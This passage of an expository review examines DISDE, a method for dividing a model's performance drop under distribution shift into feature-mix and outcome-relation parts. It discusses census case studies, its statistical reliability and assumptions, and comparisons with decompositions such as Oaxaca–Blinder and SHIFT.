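The improvement doesn't prove that language explains the difference in incomes. A model trained in California may learn that people with little English tend to earn less. It would predict low incomes for many more people in Puerto Rico, where incomes are much lower. English proficiency could therefore help even if it were only a sign of living in Puerto Rico. Adding the feature did not significantly improve the California model when the researchers applied it to South Dakota, so a feature that helps with one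 shift may not help with another.

The repaired model still wasn't good for Puerto Rico. Its accuracy rose from about 72% to about 80%, but 89.4% of the Puerto Ricans in the dataset had incomes below the threshold, so predicting "below" for everyone would have been more accurate. A small drop in performance means only that a model does about as well on the target as on its training population, so a team should also compare it with simple alternatives on the target.

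The researchers also tried a second remedy. They added 250 labelled Puerto Ricans to the California data, chosen either at random or from the occupations and other groups that the tree had picked out. The targeted cases raised accuracy more than the random ones across five types of model, and the advantage held in further tests with 100, 200 and 300 cases. Since both versions used the same number of new cases, this is the most direct evidence that a diagnosis can help a team gain more accuracy from the same amount of labelling. The benefit came mainly from the tree, however, because DISDE's three terms alone don't identify whom to sample.

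### Sorting test cases for TabPFN v2

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* used DISDE to sort test cases by type of shift, not to choose a remedy. TabPFN v2 is a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables, so it can make predictions for a new table without further training. Six of the test cases came from WhyShift and were classified with WhyShift's implementation of DISDE. Y|X shift dominated in the Puerto Rico, Hawaii and Louisiana cases. X shift dominated in the New York case and in two versions of the shift from younger to older people.

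XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both kinds of shift, but its lead was smaller under X shift. The evaluation therefore recommends TabPFN v2 for tasks with X shift, as well as for small datasets and those with balanced outcomes.

The evidence for the recommendation about X shift is weak. Two of the three WhyShift cases in that group are versions of the same income task, so the smaller gap could reflect the task rather than the type of shift. The labels are also imprecise. The evaluation classifies the Louisiana case as overwhelmingly Y|X shift, while Liu and colleagues attributed only 62% of the drop to it. Because the evaluation reports the labels without the sizes of the terms, we can't tell whether its smaller samples, a different model or a looser use of the label explains the disagreement.

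## How far can the estimates and their interpretation be trusted?

### Sampling error

DISDE's terms are estimates, and a second sample of West Virginians and Marylanders would give somewhat different ones. Cai and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for these estimates. With enough records, their errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, and quadrupling the number of records halves the curve's width. A team can therefore put a confidence interval around each term. The theorem holds even if the domain classifier's own errors shrink so slowly that halving them takes sixteen times as many records.

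The proof assumes overlap, meaning that every kind of person has at least some minimum chance of coming from either population. It also assumes that this chance changes smoothly with the features and that the team smooths the classifier less than usual. The classifier in the proof estimates the chance that someone comes from Maryland by averaging over people with similar features. Including less similar people makes the estimates steadier but more biased, and the usual choice balances the two errors. DISDE needs a narrower group because random errors in the weights largely cancel across thousands of records, while a shared bias doesn't. Cai and colleagues recommend mild undersmoothing but know of no reliable way to choose the settings automatically.

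The case studies by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. The census studies use random forests, for which they rely on similar results in the literature. When the training data contain only people aged 25 or under, anyone older must come from the target population, which violates the overlap assumption. The theorem can probably be extended to this case, since older people get a weight of zero, but the published proof doesn't cover it.

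To calculate the intervals, Cai and colleagues recommend the ordinary bootstrap. The team repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from its own records, with replacement, and recalculates the terms each time. The authors only conjecture that this works. Their proof covers the half-sample bootstrap, which draws half of the records without replacement. They prefer the ordinary version because it is simpler and its larger samples make it less sensitive to the quirks of small datasets, and they report that the two gave similar results. They also calculated standard errors from a formula based on the theorem. Three of the nine census terms show the range, in percentage points:

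| Study and term | Estimate | Ordinary bootstrap | Half-sample bootstrap | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, Y\|X shift | 6.29 | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Only young people, X shift from S to Q | 17.21 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Too many young people, X shift from P to S | 2.03 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.13 |

The two large terms are clearly above zero by any of these methods. The 2.03-point term, which the authors cited as their reason for reweighting, is less certain. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.6 points with the ordinary bootstrap and from −0.2 to 4.2 with the formula. The formula gave a larger standard error than the ordinary bootstrap for all nine terms, so a cautious team would calculate both.

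The error bars in the journal supplement extend one standard deviation each way, so they contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time.

Cai and colleagues argue that their estimator is efficient, meaning that no other well-behaved estimator of the same terms has a smaller variance in large samples. Namkoong presents this as a theorem in his slides, but the paper gives a heuristic argument for it instead of a rigorous derivation.

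The intervals don't account for repeated use of the same target data. A team that tries ten remedies on one sample and keeps the best will tend to overestimate how well that remedy works. Cai and colleagues reused their evaluation data after changing the models, and they expect the effect to be negligible in most reasonable uses.

### When few cases overlap

Low overlap makes the estimates noisy because only a few records count towards the comparison. In the age-group example, the 1,000 people from P have weights of 1/7, 1/2 or 6/7. Dividing the square of the weights' sum by the sum of their squares gives an effective sample size of about 643, so the weighted average is about as precise as a simple average over 643 people. If only 20 of the 1,000 resembled anyone in the target population, the effective sample size would be about 20. The standard error of a 30% error rate would then be about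 10 percentage points instead of 1.8. Most of the performance drops in the paper's case studies are smaller than 10 points.

If the two populations do not overlap, the Y|X term is meaningless, but the procedure will usually still produce a number because classifiers seldom give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Cai and colleagues therefore advise checking those probabilities. If the classifier assigns most cases to the correct population with high confidence, the populations may overlap too little to compare.

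Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky also recommend the usual checks on propensity scores, including calibration and balance. Calibration means that about 70% of the cases with an estimated 70% chance of coming from Q do come from Q. Balance means that the two samples have the same mix of features after weighting. In the age-group example, both weighted samples should be about 27% young, 47% middle-aged and 27% older.

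Balance is especially important because a useless classifier can pass the other checks. A classifier that gives every case the same probability α, the share of pooled cases from Q, has the correct average and is perfectly calibrated. But all its weights are equal, so weighting changes nothing and the method attributes the whole drop to the Y|X term. A weak classifier can therefore make an X shift look like a Y|X shift.

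Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate these probabilities in a very simple way. Cai has since worked with Namkoong on low overlap in causal inference. She explains on her *Research* page that when overlap is low, estimators with good large-sample properties need ad hoc adjustments to give stable results, and that the new project uses constrained optimization to avoid these adjustments.

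### Other choices of the shared distribution

Cai and colleagues compared their default formula for S with three alternatives. The first takes the smaller of p and q. The second, a clipped version, uses p + q for any group whose smaller share is at least ε times its larger share, and omits the rest. The third is meant to minimize the worst-case variance of the Y|X estimate. The table applies all four formulas to the age-group example, with terms in percentage points. The last row assumes that 10% of the pooled cases come from Q.

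| Shared distribution, before scaling | X shift, P to S | Y\|X shift | X shift, S to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: pq / (p + q) | 5.0 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Smaller share: min(p, q) | 5.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Clipped p + q, ε = 0.1 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Clipped p + q, ε = 0.2 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Worst-case variance: pq / (α³q + (1 − α)³p) | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |

The default and the smaller share give similar results here, as they did in the census studies. The clipped version depends heavily on ε. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 leaves only middle-aged people in S, because the shares of the other two groups differ by a factor of six. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky found the same sensitivity in the census data and don't recommend clipping.

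Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky reject the worst-case version because it didn't reflect the X shift they had built into the study by including too many young people. They add that worst-case assumptions may not suit real data. Another drawback, shown in the table, is that the formula makes S almost identical to Q when target cases are scarce, so the division depends on how many cases the team happened to collect.

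The cubes in that formula appear to be an algebra error. The worst-case variance is proportional to the sum over x of s(x)²/(αq(x)) + s(x)²/((1 − α)p(x)). This is smallest when s(x) is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x)), which has no cubes. The paper therefore didn't test the choice with the lowest worst-case variance. The corrected formula amounts to using the classifier's raw probabilities as weights, so it still depends on the sample sizes, though less strongly. With the same 10% of cases from Q, it gives a P-to-S term of 8.6 points.

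### What the Y|X term can hide

Even with unlimited data, the effect of a Y|X shift has no single correct size, because it depends on which distribution of features it is averaged over. In the age-group example, the risk rises by 10 points for middle-aged and older people. Their share differs between distributions, so the average effect is 7.3 points over S, 9 over Q and 4 over P. DISDE reports the average over S. A team that wants to know how much lower its current error rate would be under the old relation between features and outcomes needs the average over Q instead. The average over P measures how much worse the model would do on its original population under the new relation.

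DISDE counts a change in the relation between X and Y outside the overlap as X shift. In the version of the example with no older people in the training data, suppose the model's error rate on older people in the target population is 60% instead of 40%. The total drop grows by 12 points, all in the S-to-Q term, whether older people are hard to predict or their outcomes follow a different pattern in Q. A team acting on this term should therefore survey older people in the target population. If it surveyed them in the training population, the new model might learn the wrong relation.

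Because gains can offset losses, the Y|X term can also be zero when the model is failing people it used to serve well.

Adding a feature can turn a Y|X shift into an X shift, as education would have done in the Maryland study. It can also reduce the overlap between the populations, because the domain classifier has more information to tell them apart. A team that keeps adding features to explain a Y|X shift may end up with too few shared cases to measure what remains of it.

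### Harder cases or a worse model?

A higher error rate may mean only that the cases are harder, as may have happened in the study that trained on young people alone. Regret subtracts the loss of the best available model, which removes the unavoidable part of the error. With squared error, for example, the average loss at x is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the prediction and the average outcome. A perfect model's loss would still equal the variance, so regret relative to that model is the squared distance.

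The journal version applies DISDE's three-part division to regret. It subtracts the conditional risk of the best available model for P from R_P(x), and that of the best available model for Q from R_Q(x). Cai and colleagues' example is an employment model trained on the full 2018 population. P contains people aged 25 or under and Q contains people aged 18 or over, so S is mostly people aged 18 to 25.

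The model is less accurate on S than on either P or Q. People under 18 are easy to predict because they generally don't work, while those aged 18 to 25 are harder because they may or may not still be in school. Loss rises when X shifts from P to S and falls when X shifts from S to Q, but regret rises at both steps. As the mix moves from young adults to all adults, the model makes fewer mistakes but falls further behind the best available model. A team that looked only at the loss could miss this room for improvement.

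Part of the regret may arise because the comparison models are more flexible than the model under study, rather than because of a shift. The comparison models are random forests with trees up to six splits deep, while the trees in the model under study are at most two splits deep. Estimating regret also requires enough labelled target data to train a good comparison model, and a team with that much data could use the comparison model instead. This analysis is therefore better suited to comparing groups within a large dataset than to use in a hospital with a few hundred labelled cases.

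### Limits the authors state

Cai and colleagues note that DISDE compares only two distributions at a time. Each pair has its own shared distribution, so the Y|X terms for Maryland and Puerto Rico would describe different kinds of people even if both models were trained on data from the same state.

The loss must also be an average over individual cases. This requirement excludes the loss on the worst-off subgroup and the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms across a whole dataset. It also excludes the score of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, which depends on how the model ranks pairs of patients. The hospital would have to analyze another measure, such as the alarm's error rate at a fixed threshold.

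DISDE can help a team choose among remedies the team has already thought of or assess one it has tried, but by design the method doesn't generate new ones.

### Earlier and rival decompositions

Long before DISDE, economists separated differences in the mix of people from differences in how their characteristics relate to outcomes. Singh, Xia and colleagues note in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* that the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition of 1973 is one of the most widely used frameworks in research on income and health disparities. Suppose men average 14 years of schooling and earn $2 an hour for each year, while women average 12 years and earn $1.50 for each. Their average hourly wages are then $28 and $18, a gap of $10. If we value the two-year difference in schooling at the men's rate, it accounts for $4 of the gap, and the difference in rates accounts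 for the other $6. If we use the women's rate, the split is $3 and $7.

Applied to loss instead of wages, the wage method gives the standard two-term division of a performance drop, which also depends on the order of the changes. The wage method assumes a straight-line relation between schooling and wages, so it can give an answer even if no man and woman have the same schooling. DISDE avoids that assumption but, unlike the wage method, doesn't divide each part among individual features.

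*Why did the Model Fail?* makes the attribution more detailed by treating it as a cooperative game. The players are the separate mechanisms that generate the data. Each one's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the mechanisms could change. With only X and Y|X as players, the age-group example gives 12.5 points to X shift and 6.5 to Y|X shift, halfway between the results of the two possible orders. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of order. However, the method requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and developers seldom know the full graph. Cai and colleagues add that the method doesn't deal with feature values that are common in only one population.

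The hierarchical decomposition (2024) doesn't need a causal graph. It separates baseline features, such as a patient's background, from other features, such as treatments, and divides the drop in performance among shifts in the baseline features, the other features and the outcome. It then scores sets of features by how closely a shift in those features alone reproduces the changes in loss across different kinds of people, and uses Shapley values to divide the credit among individual features. The method can't score individual baseline features. It also can't score unrecorded features, so it couldn't have identified education in the Maryland study. It needs training data that cover the target population, and Singh and colleagues (2025) list it among methods that need unrealistically large datasets.

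That paper introduced SHIFT, which tests for harmed subgroups instead of estimating average effects. The user chooses the minimum subgroup size and the minimum performance drop that matter. SHIFT uses one part of the data to find a subgroup that may have had such a drop from X shift or Y|X shift, and tests it on the rest. This can reveal losses that cancel out in DISDE's averages. If the test is positive, SHIFT checks whether a shift in a few variables could explain the harm. It flags any explanation that the data don't rule out, so a small sample may leave many candidates.

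Singh and colleagues tried SHIFT on a neural network that predicts public health insurance coverage, trained on 3,166 records from Nebraska and applied to 12,000 from Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data. SHIFT flagged demographic variables as a possible explanation. The researchers then compared retraining the model for everyone with a targeted fix, which updated it only for the flagged subgroup and variables. The scores measure how well each model ranks people, with 50 for chance and 100 for perfect, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

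| Model | Everyone | Subgroup harmed by the original model | Subgroup harmed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 (67.0–71.4) | 59.0 (55.3–62.3) | Not reported |
| Retrained for everyone | 73.0 (71.0–75.0) | 67.3 (64.0–70.4) | 41.8 (24.6–59.2) |
| Targeted fix | 74.8 (72.8–76.8) | 67.7 (64.4–70.4) | 66.4 (46.8–83.6) |

The targeted fix and ordinary retraining both clearly helped the subgroup on which the original model did poorly, by almost the same amount. The targeted fix scored higher overall, but the intervals overlap, so its advantage is uncertain. Its largest apparent benefit was that it avoided harming another subgroup, but the intervals there are very wide.

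SHIFT was more clearly useful for a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points when the researchers moved the model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves a different population. For both kinds of shift, SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits most strongly. The researchers then found that the two hospitals' data pipelines extracted this number differently, a fault that reweighting the old records would not have fixed. After they corrected the extraction, SHIFT no longer found a subgroup with a significant drop from X shift.
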